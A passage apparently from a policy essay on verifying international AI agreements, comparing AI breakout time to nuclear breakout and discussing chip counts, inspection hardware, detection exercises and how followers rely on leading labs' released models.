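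Some researchers also think inspection could work fairly soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to build and install special verification hardware. In a summary of the case for Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

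Those systems are not ready. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own assessment lists essential work on inspections and monitoring that has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. He adds that governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the first declarations of how many chips exist, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

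The supply chain makes a chip-based measure of breakout time reasonable for some years, as long as dangerous training needs many thousands of advanced chips. The measure becomes steadily less reliable as training methods improve. If a few hundred chips were enough, they would be easier to hide than a centrifuge plant, and ASML's monopoly would no longer help much.

### What would have to be measured

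An AI breakout estimate would need more inputs than a nuclear one, and nobody yet measures several of them well.

| Input | Closest nuclear equivalent | How governments could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside monitored sites | Undeclared centrifuges | Compare factory and sales records with physical counts |
| Computing needed for a defined dangerous capability | A significant quantity and the work to produce it | Test models trained with different amounts of compute, and repeat as methods improve |
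| How much permitted AI speeds up research | None | Give similar projects to teams with and without it |
| How much a follower learns from the leader | Foreign help | Track followers after leaders stop releasing models or publishing methods |
| Time to detect cheating | Time to detect diverted uranium | Have a trusted team hide a test cluster and see how long inspectors take |
| Time to respond | The same | Rehearse the decision and the restart |

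Governments could begin with the chips, because records from a few factories already exist. They could also run the detection exercises before signing an agreement, to get a first idea of whether inspectors need two months or two years to detect a violation. This detection time matters as much as the breakout time.

The effect of AI on research is harder to measure, and it changes with every model. A team may finish a set task faster without making faster progress overall, for example if it still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Tests of today's permitted model also can't show how much a better model, built by a cheat, would speed up research. Estimates for the last and fastest part of a breakout would therefore have to be extrapolated.

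When a leader stops releasing its best models, followers' later progress can help show how much they relied on diffusion. If a follower's progress slows soon afterwards, diffusion was probably important, and a halted leader would have longer before the follower caught up than the follower's lag suggests. If the follower keeps its pace, it depends more on its own research, and in Gan's model a follower six months behind might catch up in six months or less. This evidence would be imperfect, because followers could still learn from older models, leaked methods or stolen weights.
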